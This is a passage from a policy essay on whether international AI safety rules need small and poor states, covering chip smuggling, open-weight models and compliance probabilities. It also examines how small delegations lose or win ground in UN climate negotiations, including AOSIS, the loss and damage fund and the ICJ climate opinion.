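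The comparison with waste exports is limited because a waste exporter needed only a dumping ground, while a frontier data centre needs a huge, steady supply of electricity, billions of dollars and chips that the American government controls. The large foreign sites in Epoch AI's database of computing clusters are in places that can offer power and money. They include a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a 1.5-gigawatt campus in Saudi Arabia and a one-gigawatt campus in India. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), describes Gulf states trying to attract developers with energy and capital while limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition slow construction in the United States. None of those obstacles is a safety rule, but companies that have moved for electricity could later benefit from weaker safety rules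 too.

The states that an agreement on data centres must include are mostly rich or middle-income. A poor country with cheap hydropower could become an exception. Bitcoin miners moved into Ethiopia for its electricity after China banned mining in 2021, but they could use chips that needed no American export licence.

Export controls give the United States some power over sites abroad. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites them both as proof that states still matter and as a warning. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of certain advanced models, but its successor declined to enforce the rule. A small country that relied on American policy to stop relocation would depend on decisions it cannot influence.

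Smugglers also evade the controls by sending chips through third countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. Malaysia is neither poor nor fragile, but smugglers could use any port where customs officers are few or badly paid, so a low-capacity state can affect whether the controls work even if it has no data centres.

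Even so, the effect of smuggling depends on the total number of chips smuggled, which is roughly 4% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Each leak weakens a limit on training without destroying it on its own.

### Openly released models

A safety regime needs every state when a dangerous model can be copied freely. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so strict laws in 189 countries cannot undo its publication in the 190th. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written for the research centre GovAI before the Bletchley summit, Adan gives the example of software that helps design biological weapons. One country's failure to prevent the software's publication could affect the whole world.

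A country can be the weakest link only if somebody there can build the tool. Biological design tools need comparatively little compute, so the countries where this is possible already far outnumber those where somebody can train a frontier model. Their number will keep growing as techniques spread and training gets cheaper. A task that a few states can manage this year may need dozens a few years later.

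Fragile states matter most to other countries' safety after a model is published, when safety depends on what each country does with its own laboratories, police and computer networks. A criminal group can run a downloaded model in a country with no cybercrime unit and attack hospitals in another. The hospitals' own defences matter a good deal, but so does whether the first country is willing and able to investigate.

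### What 99% compliance amounts to

Suppose that a rule against publishing such tools works only if all of 190 states comply, and that each complies with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that all of them comply is

0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15

The rule fails about 85% of the time, although on average fewer than two states break it.

Leaving countries out makes full compliance even less likely. If the 25 low-income countries had no part in the rule and each complied with a probability of only 0.90, the chance of full compliance would fall to about 1.4%. Including them, and helping them until they complied as reliably as the others, would raise it back to 15%. That tenfold improvement is a good reason to include them, but nobody should rely on a rule that works 15% of the time. Even if each state complied with a probability of 0.999, the rule would fail about one time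 in six.

A rule that still works when a few states fail is far more reliable. If it can tolerate up to five failures among the 190 states, and each state has a 0.99 chance of succeeding, it works almost 99% of the time. Governments can create this tolerance by adding layers of protection. If a dangerous design tool appears online, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can still screen their orders, and hospitals can still watch for unusual infections.

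The 0.99 figure is invented, and states do not fail independently. A regional war or a fault in widely used software can disable several governments at once, so an allowance of five might be too small. Criminals also look for the country where enforcement has failed, so each failure does more harm than it would if they came across it by chance.

### The case for including almost everyone

Adan argues for broad inclusion partly because capabilities are spreading and partly because governments that take part early are more likely to stay committed. Early participants can also object to a framing before it becomes fixed. For example, a text that treats the spread of technology chiefly as a danger will look to many poor countries like a plan to hold back their development. Adan also warns that excluded countries may join a rival group, and notes that China had announced an AI study group within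 the BRICS alliance.

Adan's historical evidence is less convincing. It consists of two agreements led by major economies, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which Adan thinks faltered because they excluded other countries. Exclusion did create mistrust, but opposition within the rich countries was enough to defeat both. France's withdrawal did much to end the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

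Even the poorest state can contribute legitimacy. A rule is legitimate when those meant to follow it accept that its makers had the right to make it. Podar and colleagues fear that governments will dismiss an agreement without the global South as Western or neo-colonial and comply less. Legitimacy matters most where compliance is voluntary and hard to check, as when a customs service decides whether to spend a morning opening crates of servers. It matters less where a few states can enforce the rule themselves.

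A signature alone, such as Sierra Leone's on the Paris Call, does little to win acceptance for a regime. Wide participation does not guarantee acceptance either. Podar and colleagues cite the UN's migration compact, which several governments, including the United States, pulled out of even though the negotiations were open to all member states.

Chesterman, a legal scholar who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, thinks the best argument for a global regime may be that anything smaller will not work, because bad actors can move or hide their location. The UN-centred view rests on the same argument, and Guterres acted on that view when he asked in Bridgetown for a framework open to every country. The argument fits cybercrime and openly released models well, but it is much less persuasive for training runs that need gigawatts of power.

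### The case for starting small

Adan gives a fair account of the opposing case for starting with a small group, which reaches agreement faster. The countries that host the leading developers produce most of the risk, so their agreement may be enough for now. Other countries can join later, as they did with the global minimum corporate tax, which began in the OECD and the G20 and grew to more than 130 countries.

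Secrecy also limits how many states can take part. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is itself dangerous, and no government will circulate it to 190 delegations. Chesterman reports that the Trump administration's arrangements for examining frontier models before release are voluntary and that its benchmarking process is classified. GovAI's *Voice and Access in AI* accepts that such security concerns lead frontier states to restrict access. It proposes safety assurances that would let other countries use the technology, and have some say over it, without weakening security. This could work for access to finished models, but it would not include low-income countries in officials' discussions of the test itself.

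Supporters of small groups also fear that each new participant will add a concern until little time remains for safety. The summits offer some support for this, since the Paris summit turned away from safety and India's then emphasized the distribution of benefits, as Chesterman notes. But France and India set those agendas as hosts. Small and poor states had little to do with the change, and excluding them would not have prevented it.

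Environmental treaties offer examples of how a small group of states might draw in others. Anomaly explains that once enough countries had signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed outside. Staying outside therefore cost more as membership grew. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change set limits for only 38 wealthy countries, which gave the rest a reason to free-ride and gave the 38 no assurance that their efforts would be enough.

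An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol by reserving the best chips for countries that follow its rules. But as Anomaly cautions, Montreal was cheap to obey because the banned chemicals had good substitutes. Under an AI agreement, a country with two customs inspectors might lose access to the chips because it could not afford to comply. That would punish the country for being poor without reducing smuggling.

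### Matching the arguments to the tasks

Chesterman's doubts apply to both large and small groups of states. Private companies decide what to build and when to release it, and states have been reluctant to bind them. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed themselves to making their laws on digital technology comply with human rights, but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect those rights. There was also little appetite or money for ambitious institutions. He thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He allows that shallow commitments can be useful, since human rights law also began with many states making light commitments, but that law took decades to develop, which is a long time given how fast AI changes.

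For limits on frontier training, a few states are enough for now. The United States and China have to agree, Taiwan's position in chipmaking makes it hard to leave out, and the Gulf states need to join before much more computing capacity moves there. Waiting for 190 states to sign would delay the limits and make them barely more effective. A few states are also enough for research into better tests, because one good laboratory can supply everyone if it shares its results.

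Stopping chip smuggling calls for a middle-sized group of states, which governments should choose based on trade routes rather than income. The case for near-universal membership is strongest for cybercrime and the misuse of open models, where rules also have to allow for some failures and richer countries have to pay for part of the work.

If the few states that host the frontier developers decide who may train the most capable models, they may reduce the risk of losing control of AI but also concentrate power by making their own advantage permanent. This complicates the case for a small group and gives poor countries good reason to demand a say in limits on training, even though those limits would work without their participation.

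## How small delegations lose ground in climate negotiations

A government gains little from having a say in the rules if it cannot send enough people to the negotiations. The UN climate talks are the best-studied case. Since 1995, nearly all governments have met almost every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP) to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), and their technical negotiators usually meet again in Bonn in June. The talks work by consensus, so every state, from Eritrea to China, has the same formal power to propose wording or block a decision.

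Poor states send fewer people to negotiations, mainly because they cannot afford to send more (Chasek and Rajamani, *Steps toward Enhanced Parity*, 2003). Schroeder, Boykoff and Spiers (2012) add that governments also differ in how much they care about the subject, so a small delegation is sometimes a choice. *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations* (Klöck and Castro, 2022) examined the participant lists of 54 climate meetings from 1995 to 2019 for 112 countries with at most 11 million people. On average, 13 of these countries sent nobody to a COP and 27 sent nobody to the technical sessions.

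### From the visa queue to the closing plenary

The difficulties can begin before delegates leave home. Countries that host a COP usually give delegates free, fast visas. Germany has no such procedure for the Bonn sessions, so delegates from LDCs apply like ordinary travellers, according to *Paper walls*, published by the London research institute IIED.

Delegates who do get a visa have to arrive early, because groups of countries agree their positions beforehand. For COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the UNFCCC secretariat scheduled the LDCs' preparatory meeting for 3 and 4 November and those of the small islands and the African Group both for 5 and 6 November. Guinea-Bissau belongs to all three groups, so its delegates had to split up before the conference opened.

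Small delegations also struggle to keep up with the reading. A COP generates hundreds of pages of proposals and drafts, many of them during the session. Most drafting happens in informal meetings held in English without interpretation, which adds to the work of a delegate from Niger or Guinea-Bissau. New drafts also tend to come late and all at once. At COP30 in Belém, Brazil, many delegates spent much of one day waiting for texts or instructions and then negotiated through the night, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 19 November 2025* (2025). The wait was longer at COP31 in Antalya, where no texts came out between Thursday and the early hours of Sunday, according to Chatterjee and Kung's *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026). They write for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation that blames the European Union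 for the outcome, and they rely partly on unnamed sources. A large delegation can give each new draft to a specialist, but Panke found in her work on small states that the same person in a small delegation covers several subjects.

Sessions at the climate talks often overlap. A formal rule allows no more than two meetings at a time, but it doesn't cover informal consultations. In 2010 governments tried to reduce the actual number of simultaneous meetings to six. Klöck and Castro report that four years later, an observer at COP20 counted at least 17 at once. At COP30 the organisers scheduled at least 15 sessions in a single evening, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). A small state can try to follow only the subjects it cares about most, but sessions on those may clash too. One island delegate at COP26 complained that many of the sessions on adapting to climate change ran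 in parallel, according to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Everyday Inequalities at COP26*.

Delegates usually negotiate the hardest wording in small closed groups, which they call "informal informals". Chairs call these at short notice, often while other sessions are running. Sivendra Michael, Fiji's chief negotiator, recalls consultations in Antalya that began with ten minutes' warning. His team attended every one because, as he writes in *Why we stay in the room* (Michael, 2026), "an empty chair can mean key text is written without us". A delegation of two cannot keep someone free for such meetings.

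Finally, the talks run over. The last session of COP25 ended more than 40 hours late, and COP31 collapsed nearly 48 hours after its official close, making it the longest UN climate summit on record, according to *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Large delegations sleep in shifts, but Michael's team went almost two days without sleep, even though Fiji is well staffed by small-island standards. Some delegates from poorer countries have booked flights they cannot afford to change. By the Saturday in Antalya, Chatterjee and Kung report, many delegations were leaving and the organisers worried about losing the quorum, the minimum number of states that must be present. Negotiators were still arguing over the main political text.

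A delegation can lose in one year what it learned the year before. When one of two negotiators retires or changes ministry, the country loses half its experience. However, Klöck and Castro found that small delegations from developing countries were on average more likely than large ones to send the same people to successive COPs, and that the most experienced negotiators came from teams of only a handful. The data therefore do not show that small delegations are generally less experienced, but experience varies most among the smallest teams. One may send a veteran of twenty meetings one year and a newcomer the next.

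### Two delegates and six rooms

If six sessions run at once and a country has two delegates, it can follow at most a third of them. That figure assumes that the delegates do nothing else all day. A better estimate compares the hours they can spend in sessions with the hours of sessions on offer:

share covered = (delegates × hours each can attend) ÷ (parallel sessions × hours they run)

Suppose that sessions run for 12 hours a day, six at a time. Each delegate needs an hour for meals and rest, two to read drafts and report to the capital, two for meetings of the country's negotiating groups, and one to see other governments privately, which leaves six hours for sessions. Two delegates can then attend 12 of the 72 hours of sessions, or 17%. If there are 17 sessions at once, as at COP20, they can attend 6%.

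| Delegates | Six parallel sessions | Seventeen parallel sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | 25% | 9% |
| 15 | 100% | 44% |

The hours are invented, but any realistic ones give a similar result. Coverage is worse at night, because if two delegates take turns sleeping, their country has someone in only one of the six rooms.

The 17% is a serious limit, even though no state needs to follow everything and colleagues from friendly countries can take notes. A delegate cannot know in advance which meeting will produce the wording that matters to their country.

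Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, put the minimum for proper participation at about 15 delegates, though they admit that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They cite a survey of small-island negotiators in which three-quarters thought ten or fewer would be enough. Other observers saw delegations of around 17 badly stretched. Fifteen is probably about right for a COP, with its side events and press conferences, but more than a country needs if it has only two or three priorities.

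### The delegations at COP30 and COP31

By that standard many poor countries now have people to spare. The table gives a selection of registered delegations, taken from Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025) and Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026):

| Country | Conference | Delegates |
|---|---|---|
| China | COP30 | 789 |
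| Democratic Republic of the Congo (LDC, fragile) | COP30 | 556 |
| Chad (LDC, fragile) | COP30 | 528 |
| United Kingdom | COP30 | 210 |
| Niger (LDC, fragile) | COP30 | 3 |
| Tuvalu (LDC, fragile) | COP30 | 3 |
| China | COP31 | 1,021 |
| Uganda (LDC) | COP31 | 627 |
| United Kingdom | COP31 | 255 |
| Eritrea (LDC, fragile) | COP31 | 3 |

Afghanistan, Myanmar and the United States registered nobody for COP30, and Myanmar and the United States stayed away again in 2026. The United States was absent both times for reasons unrelated to capacity.

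Chad had more than twice as many people on the list as Britain, but this does not mean it had twice the negotiating strength, because delegation lists also include ministers' aides, business people, campaigners and journalists. Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Kenya registered 765 people for COP28 but said only 51 of them were negotiators or otherwise essential. If Uganda's list for Antalya had the same proportion, it included about 42 negotiators and other essential people. The lists are also provisional. Fewer than 43,000 of the roughly 56,000 people who registered for COP30 attended.

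Delegation sizes also vary widely from year to year. Rwanda sent 11 people to COP23 and 191 to COP28. Tuvalu averaged 26 across the eight COPs from 2015 to 2023 but registered only three for COP30 in Belém, where hotel prices were so high that Brazil offered poor countries free cabins on cruise ships. Klöck and colleagues found that, over the same eight COPs, 105 countries had a delegation of 15 or fewer at least once, and 31 averaged below 15. Delegation size correlated more strongly with population than with income (rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.38), so small delegations typically come from countries with small populations, which may or may not be poor.

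Attendance at the technical sessions gives a more reliable picture than attendance at COPs, because few people go who have no part in the negotiations. Between 1995 and 2019, Sierra Leone sent an average of ten government delegates to COPs and two to the technical sessions. Norway, which has fewer inhabitants, sent 44 and 20. Guinea had 398 people at the Paris COP in 2015 and two at the next session in Bonn. Negotiators do much of the detailed drafting at the technical sessions, so by the time a large delegation arrives for the COP, the options under discussion are often ones that other countries proposed.

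### The AI meetings of 2026

AI diplomacy is still far smaller than climate diplomacy. The main international meetings of 2026 that a low-income government could hope to attend were these:

| Date | Place | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| February | New Delhi | AI summit in the series begun at Bletchley |
| 6–7 July | Geneva | First session of the Global Dialogue |
| 9 November | Paris | Signing of the Paris Call |
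| 23 November | Bridgetown | Special Summit on AI Safety |

The Finnish-Norwegian call of 21 September also asked governments for a decision, though not necessarily for a trip.

None of the four meetings overlapped, so one official could have attended them all. But for a country such as the imaginary Oriba, which has only one person working on the subject, her time is the main constraint. If each meeting takes her ten days of reading and consulting beforehand, four working days to attend, including travel, and two days of reporting afterwards, the four meetings take 64 days, or 29% of a 220-day working year. A ministry with six specialists could do the same work with about 5% of its staff time.

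The AI and climate meetings clashed twice. COP31 opened in Antalya on 9 November, the day of the signing in Paris, so a foreign ministry with one specialist in multilateral talks could cover only one of the two events. COP31 was due to end on Friday the 20th, leaving a weekend to reach Barbados for the Bridgetown summit on Monday, but its closing plenary resumed on Sunday afternoon. Anyone who stayed to the end had little chance of reaching Barbados on time, although the summit did let people take part online.

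In many governments the environment ministry handles climate and a digital ministry handles AI, so when meetings on the two subjects clash, only the foreign ministry, the head of government and the travel budget have to cover both. In the smallest governments the same few people handle both subjects. Organisers could avoid such clashes at no cost by checking the UN calendar before they set a date.

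An official who attended all four meetings would still have had no part in most of the drafting. In climate talks, the small closed groups form during the conference, where a determined delegate can find a way in. But the sponsors of a leaders' call agree on the wording among themselves before most governments have heard of it.

### Travel funds, training and borrowed advisers

The oldest remedy is to pay for delegates' travel. A UNFCCC trust fund covers two delegates from each eligible developing country at a COP, and three from LDCs and small island states. Without it, many of these countries could not attend the negotiations, particularly the technical sessions, according to Klöck and colleagues. But under the assumptions above, three delegates can cover only a quarter of six parallel sessions, and the fund would have to quadruple its support to bring LDCs near the threshold of 15 delegates.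 Klöck and colleagues think an increase on that scale is very unlikely. Travel funding also does not help delegates whose visas have not arrived.

The trust fund that Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want for the Global Dialogue would probably do more good per dollar. The Dialogue is short, and one or two extra people would make a visible difference to a delegation there. The fund would help most if it paid for the same people every year and covered both their travel and their time at home between sessions.

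Donors have also trained negotiators. CDKN, a network that advises developing countries on climate policy, describes a decade of such projects, some of which paid for travel while others helped governments work out a strategy (CDKN 2013). Its own programme, started in July 2011 with British money, offered legal and technical advice as well as training, according to a CDKN working paper. The effect on results is difficult to measure because many governments shape each decision and donors tend to pick countries that already want to negotiate. Governments also lose the benefit of training when the trainee leaves the job. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands took a more direct approach, spending heavily to send the same team to every session.

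A small state can add expertise most quickly by putting advisers from outside government, such as academics or think-tank lawyers, on its delegation. Some of these advisers work for different countries at different meetings. Klöck and Castro found that LDCs and small islands use them most, especially when they have around ten government delegates. In rich countries' delegations, the average share of such experts never exceeded 10%. A few delegations consisted of a single outside expert, so nobody present answered to the government.

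This evidence shows how often states borrow advisers, but not what the advisers achieve. An adviser can explain a draft within the hour, which is valuable when talks run late into the night, but takes that knowledge away when the contract ends. Advisers on AI would also be hard to find, because most people who can interpret a model evaluation work for AI companies, universities in rich countries, or the governments that small delegations would be negotiating with.

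Limits on the number of parallel meetings would help every small delegation and cost nothing. They have mostly failed, as the counts from COP20 and COP30 show, because the agenda has grown and governments add items far more readily than they delete them. Klöck and colleagues propose trimming the agenda and moving some technical work online. They also discuss capping the size of delegations, which they concede is not politically feasible for now. Online sessions remove the need for airfare and visas, but they require a reliable connection, and officials who join from their own offices still have their ordinary work to do. At COP30 only 40 parties registered anyone to attend remotely, and nearly all of those registered fewer than ten people.

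Organisers of AI meetings have an easier task than the UNFCCC because they have no agenda built up over thirty years to cut. A rule limiting the Global Dialogue to two sessions at once would be simple to adopt in 2027, but much harder after a few years of growth.

### Influence without numbers

Large delegations do not guarantee success, as Klöck and colleagues point out. Congo's hundreds of delegates give it no obvious advantage over a country with twenty good ones. Researchers attribute Saudi Arabia's unusual influence on the climate talks partly to its skilful lead negotiator, who returned for years, and partly to its oil. Small states have at times been very influential in UN conferences, the European Union and the World Trade Organization, usually when they concentrated on a few issues, chaired meetings and began persuading others early.

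This objection is right about large delegations but mostly wrong about very small ones. Going from 50 negotiators to 500 adds little, but going from two to ten lets a country follow its own priorities, send someone to a meeting called at ten minutes' notice and still have someone awake on the last night. Skill matters in both cases, but even a brilliant negotiator cannot attend two meetings at once.

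The sociologist Danielle Falzon has interviewed dozens of negotiators and other participants from rich and poor countries at most of the COPs since 2016. She argues that success in the talks depends on how long people stay in the room, how polished their presentations are and how fluent they are in bureaucratic language, according to Inside Climate News' *Built to Fail*. Her paper, *The Ideal Delegation*, calls this institutional privilege. Rich countries' civil services already produce such delegates, so even if donors pay for a poor country to send more people, it still competes on terms that suit its rivals. One LDC negotiator told her that ten delegates was the minimum, which suggests that negotiators in that position want both more colleagues and a different way of working.

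Michael's experience in Antalya partly fits her account. Fiji's team did stay in the room, and one country after another told it privately that they supported the Pacific's priorities, but some of them argued the opposite in larger meetings. Fiji did not get the text it wanted, but it helped stop one it considered worse, which called for more carbon capture and left out fossil fuels. The EU and Panama also refused that text, so the small islands did not block it alone.

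A consensus rule gives even the smallest delegation some bargaining power, because one delegate who has instructions and stays until the talks end can block a text. Writing a text takes a team that has been there since the first draft. The AI texts of 2026 had no consensus rule, so an official from a low-income country could rely only on persuasion.

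## How poor and small states have won concessions in climate negotiations

Small delegations can cover far more of a climate conference if they divide the sessions among themselves. Under the assumptions above, two delegates can attend 6% of 17 parallel sessions. A group of 39 countries with three delegates each could keep three people in every session, provided the countries agree beforehand what their delegates will say. Working in groups, poor and small states have obtained a global temperature goal, a fund for climate damage and an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, but so far very little money.

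### How the groups divide the work

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) was formed in 1990, before formal talks on the climate convention began. It has 39 members and five observers, according to Ourbak and Magnan's *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (2017). Members range from Singapore to Guinea-Bissau. Ourbak dealt with low-lying countries for the French presidency of the Paris conference, so he saw the islands' methods firsthand and had some reason to think well of them.

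The LDC Group consists of the countries the UN classifies as least developed, and the African Group of Negotiators represents all 54 African states. Nearly all of these countries also belong to the G77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly when its members agree.

Members of each group agree on a common position before a session and then divide up the topics. One delegate follows each topic, speaks for the group on it and reports back. In Antalya, for example, Bangladesh spoke for all the LDCs on climate damage, according to Hong's *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (2026). A country with two delegates can therefore follow one subject closely and rely on the group for the rest.

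The chair of each group rotates among its member governments, usually about every two years. The chairing government's officials do most of the daily work with a few advisers, often paid by foreign donors or research institutes. The African Group also answers to the continent's environment ministers and heads of state. Their endorsement gives the group's positions more weight but makes those positions slower to change.

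Some negotiators represent both a country and a negotiating group. In Paris, Ian Fry spoke for Tuvalu and the LDC Group, so Tuvalu could make its points twice.

Betzold (2010), in *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations*, argues that AOSIS gained influence between 1990 and 1997 by "borrowing" power, since its members had almost none of their own. A small island cannot threaten trade sanctions, but it can draw on the authority of scientists, press attention and the weight of larger allies. Ourbak and Magnan cite the well-known example of the Maldives government, which held a cabinet meeting under water weeks before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference.

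### The 1.5°C goal

In 2008, when most large emitters were discussing a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) began calling for a limit below 1.5°C. It got the number into the official process by pressing for an agenda item called the structured expert dialogue, in which scientists answered governments' questions about the long-term goal. The dialogue's final report mentioned 1.5°C, so negotiators could no longer treat the figure as merely the islands' opinion.

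AOSIS also looked for allies, starting with the LDCs and African countries. By the 2015 Paris conference, more than 100 countries supported the target, though the major emitters were still reluctant. Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, helped build the High Ambition Coalition, which brought small islands together with the European Union and the United States.

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) announced in advance which three points it would not give up: its members' special status as vulnerable countries, the 1.5°C goal and separate recognition of climate damage. It repeated the list in the last days of the conference, so ministers looking for a deal knew what the islands would need.

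Small-island representatives asked for a goal of "well below 1.5 degrees", according to the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*. Article 2 of the agreement commits governments to holding warming well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. The treaty therefore includes the islands' number, but with a weaker commitment than the one to 2°C. The islands also got governments to invite the UN's climate science panel to report on 1.5°C in 2018, and that report gave campaigners and governments a scientific basis for net-zero targets around 2050.

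The goal does not tell any country how much to cut. The UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which governments in Antalya did not adopt, projects about 2.6°C of warming if countries carry out their plans in full. Some projections from before the Paris Agreement exceeded 4°C. The islands can claim some credit for that improvement, as can the engineers who made solar panels cheap, but 2.6°C is still far above the limit the islands said they needed to survive.

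### The loss and damage fund

"Loss and damage" is the negotiators' term for harm from climate change that countries have not managed to prevent or adapt to. The Alliance of Small Island States raised the issue in the early 1990s, when Vanuatu proposed on its behalf that rich countries finance an insurance pool for islands facing sea-level rise. Rich countries resisted for three decades because they feared that paying would amount to admitting liability.

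In Paris, small island states won an article on loss and damage, separate from the one on adaptation. In return, they accepted an accompanying decision that ruled out using the article as a basis for liability or compensation. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the G77 asked for a mechanism to fund responses to such damage, but the conference agreed only to a series of discussions.

In 2022 Pakistan chaired the G77, and the bloc got funding for loss and damage onto the formal agenda of COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, months after floods had covered much of Pakistan. AOSIS concentrated on a single demand, a decision at that conference to create a fund, and was willing to leave the details for later. Late in the second week the European Union dropped its opposition, on condition that the money went to the most vulnerable countries and that more governments paid in. That offer might have split the G77,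 since many members could not expect to qualify, but the bloc held together, and the United States then dropped its opposition too.

The decision created a fund for developing countries that are "particularly vulnerable" to climate change, according to the UNFCCC's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. It did not define the phrase or specify who had to pay. Governments made the fund operational at COP28 in 2023 and pledged $661 million there. They added only about $144 million over the next two years, and all contributions are voluntary, according to Climate Funds Update (2026). The United States left the fund's board in 2025.

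Developing countries began applying to the loss and damage fund in December 2025. They had submitted 176 requests by July 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Nepal's $20m 'loss-and-damage' claim only covers 0.7% of flood costs* (2026). Palmuu's *Loss & Damage Fund* (2026) reports that the fund's board added $92 million that month to the amount set aside for these requests. By mid-November the fund had paid out nothing and expected to start in 2027, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Historisk fond til klimaerstatninger kan blive tømt næste år* (2026).

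| Stage | Amount | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by developing countries | $2.8 billion | July | Carbon Brief |
| Pledged by donors | $822 million | September | Carbon Brief |
| Available to the fund | $474 million | July | Palmuu |
| Set aside for requests | $342 million | July | Palmuu |
| Paid to countries | $0 | November | B.T. |

Even if every donor paid in full, the fund could meet only 29% of the requests. The gap between pledges and available money includes $197 million from donors that had not yet signed a contribution agreement and $128 million from donors that had signed but not yet paid.

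Flash floods in Nepal on 26 August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people and caused damage and losses that the government put at $2.7 billion. Nepal asked the fund for $20 million, the most that it gives to one project. The fund's board held its first extraordinary meeting on 22 October, eight weeks after the floods, according to the campaign group Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026). The board provisionally set aside $21.6 million.

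In Antalya, the LDCs wanted the conference to call on developed countries to give the fund new, predictable grants. Hong, who writes for the Third World Network and spoke for environmental groups at the fund's July board meeting, reports that the adopted text no longer even mentioned the importance of adequate resources. Across public climate finance as a whole, pledges fell by more than 70% in 2026, according to Gabbatiss's *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (2026).

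### The walkout in Baku

At COP29 in Baku in November 2024, governments had to agree on a new goal for climate finance. Developing countries wanted $1.3 trillion a year. AOSIS and the LDC Group also wanted guaranteed minimum shares of $39 billion a year for the islands and $220 billion for the LDCs. On the Saturday, after the conference was due to end, both groups walked out of a meeting on the draft, complaining that nobody had consulted them.

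Those who had walked out came back, and early on Sunday the conference adopted a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. The text includes $1.3 trillion only as a target for finance from all public and private sources, and it contains no minimum shares. Friday's draft had set the main figure at $250 billion, but rich countries had already signalled before the walkout that they could go to $300 billion.

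A veto gives a state little leverage if it needs the agreement more than its opponents do. The consensus rule let the two groups threaten to block the deal, but carrying out the threat would probably have left them worse off. Donald Trump, who had promised to leave the Paris Agreement, was due to take office two months later, and no later conference was likely to offer more.

### Vanuatu and the International Court of Justice

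The campaign for a court opinion began outside the climate talks, with 27 Pacific law students, according to Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change's *One Year On from the ICJ Climate Ruling* (2026). In 2019 they started looking for a government that would take their idea to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Vanuatu agreed and formed a core group of countries from several regions, which drafted the question and collected more than 130 sponsors. The General Assembly adopted the request without a vote in March 2023.

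Vanuatu asked the International Court of Justice only to state what international law already required of states on climate change and the legal consequences of breaking it. A government could support that request without promising money or emissions cuts. The request also needed only a majority in the UN General Assembly, whereas a single oil exporter could have blocked it at a COP, where decisions require consensus.

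The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025, in an opinion that is not binding. It found that both general international law and the climate treaties require states to take stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches this duty may have to end the breach, guarantee not to repeat it, and make full reparation. *UN* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Climate Rights International, explains that a state may also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions.

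Vanuatu then sought a General Assembly resolution to put the ICJ's opinion into practice. Its first draft demanded full compensation, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* reported that the United States tried to have the measure withdrawn. On 20 May 2026 the Assembly passed a weaker text by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. It asks the Secretary-General for a report in 2027 on improving compliance and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2028, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The report may not imply that any state is responsible for a breach, and the UN must produce it without extra money.

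The ICJ's advisory opinion has had more effect in national and regional courts. In January 2026 the Hague District Court relied on it in ruling that the Dutch government had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands, according to Cannon's *Dutch court draws on ICJ advisory opinion to rule the Dutch government* (2026). Pindham and Bradeen also trace its influence on rulings in Canada and France. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights cited the opinion in holding that governments must assess the emissions from burning exported oil and gas before approving new projects.

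These rulings may lead rich countries to cut emissions faster, which would help Vanuatu indirectly, but none of them makes a rich state pay a poor one. *A tool for turbulent times?* (Bauer, Makomere and Mbeva, 2026) recommends using the opinion in climate diplomacy but warns against treating it as a substitute for negotiation. That advice seems right, although the opinion has already achieved more in court than the Assembly's follow-up is likely to achieve.

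### The costs of joining a coalition

The G77 includes both the countries most exposed to climate change and some of the largest oil exporters. *The Group of 77 in the International Climate Negotiations*, an analysis from before the Paris Agreement, described how oil exporters' efforts to slow the talks harmed the least developed countries and small island states in the same bloc.

Saudi Arabia shows why the poorer members nonetheless stay. It voted against the resolution on the court opinion in May 2026. Two months later, on the loss and damage fund's board, it led the push for stronger language on what developed countries owe. The Arab Group took the same position in Antalya, while stressing that contributions from developing countries, which include Saudi Arabia, are voluntary. The oil exporters are therefore useful allies to Malawi or Tuvalu on money, but they obstruct the emission cuts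 that would reduce the damage.

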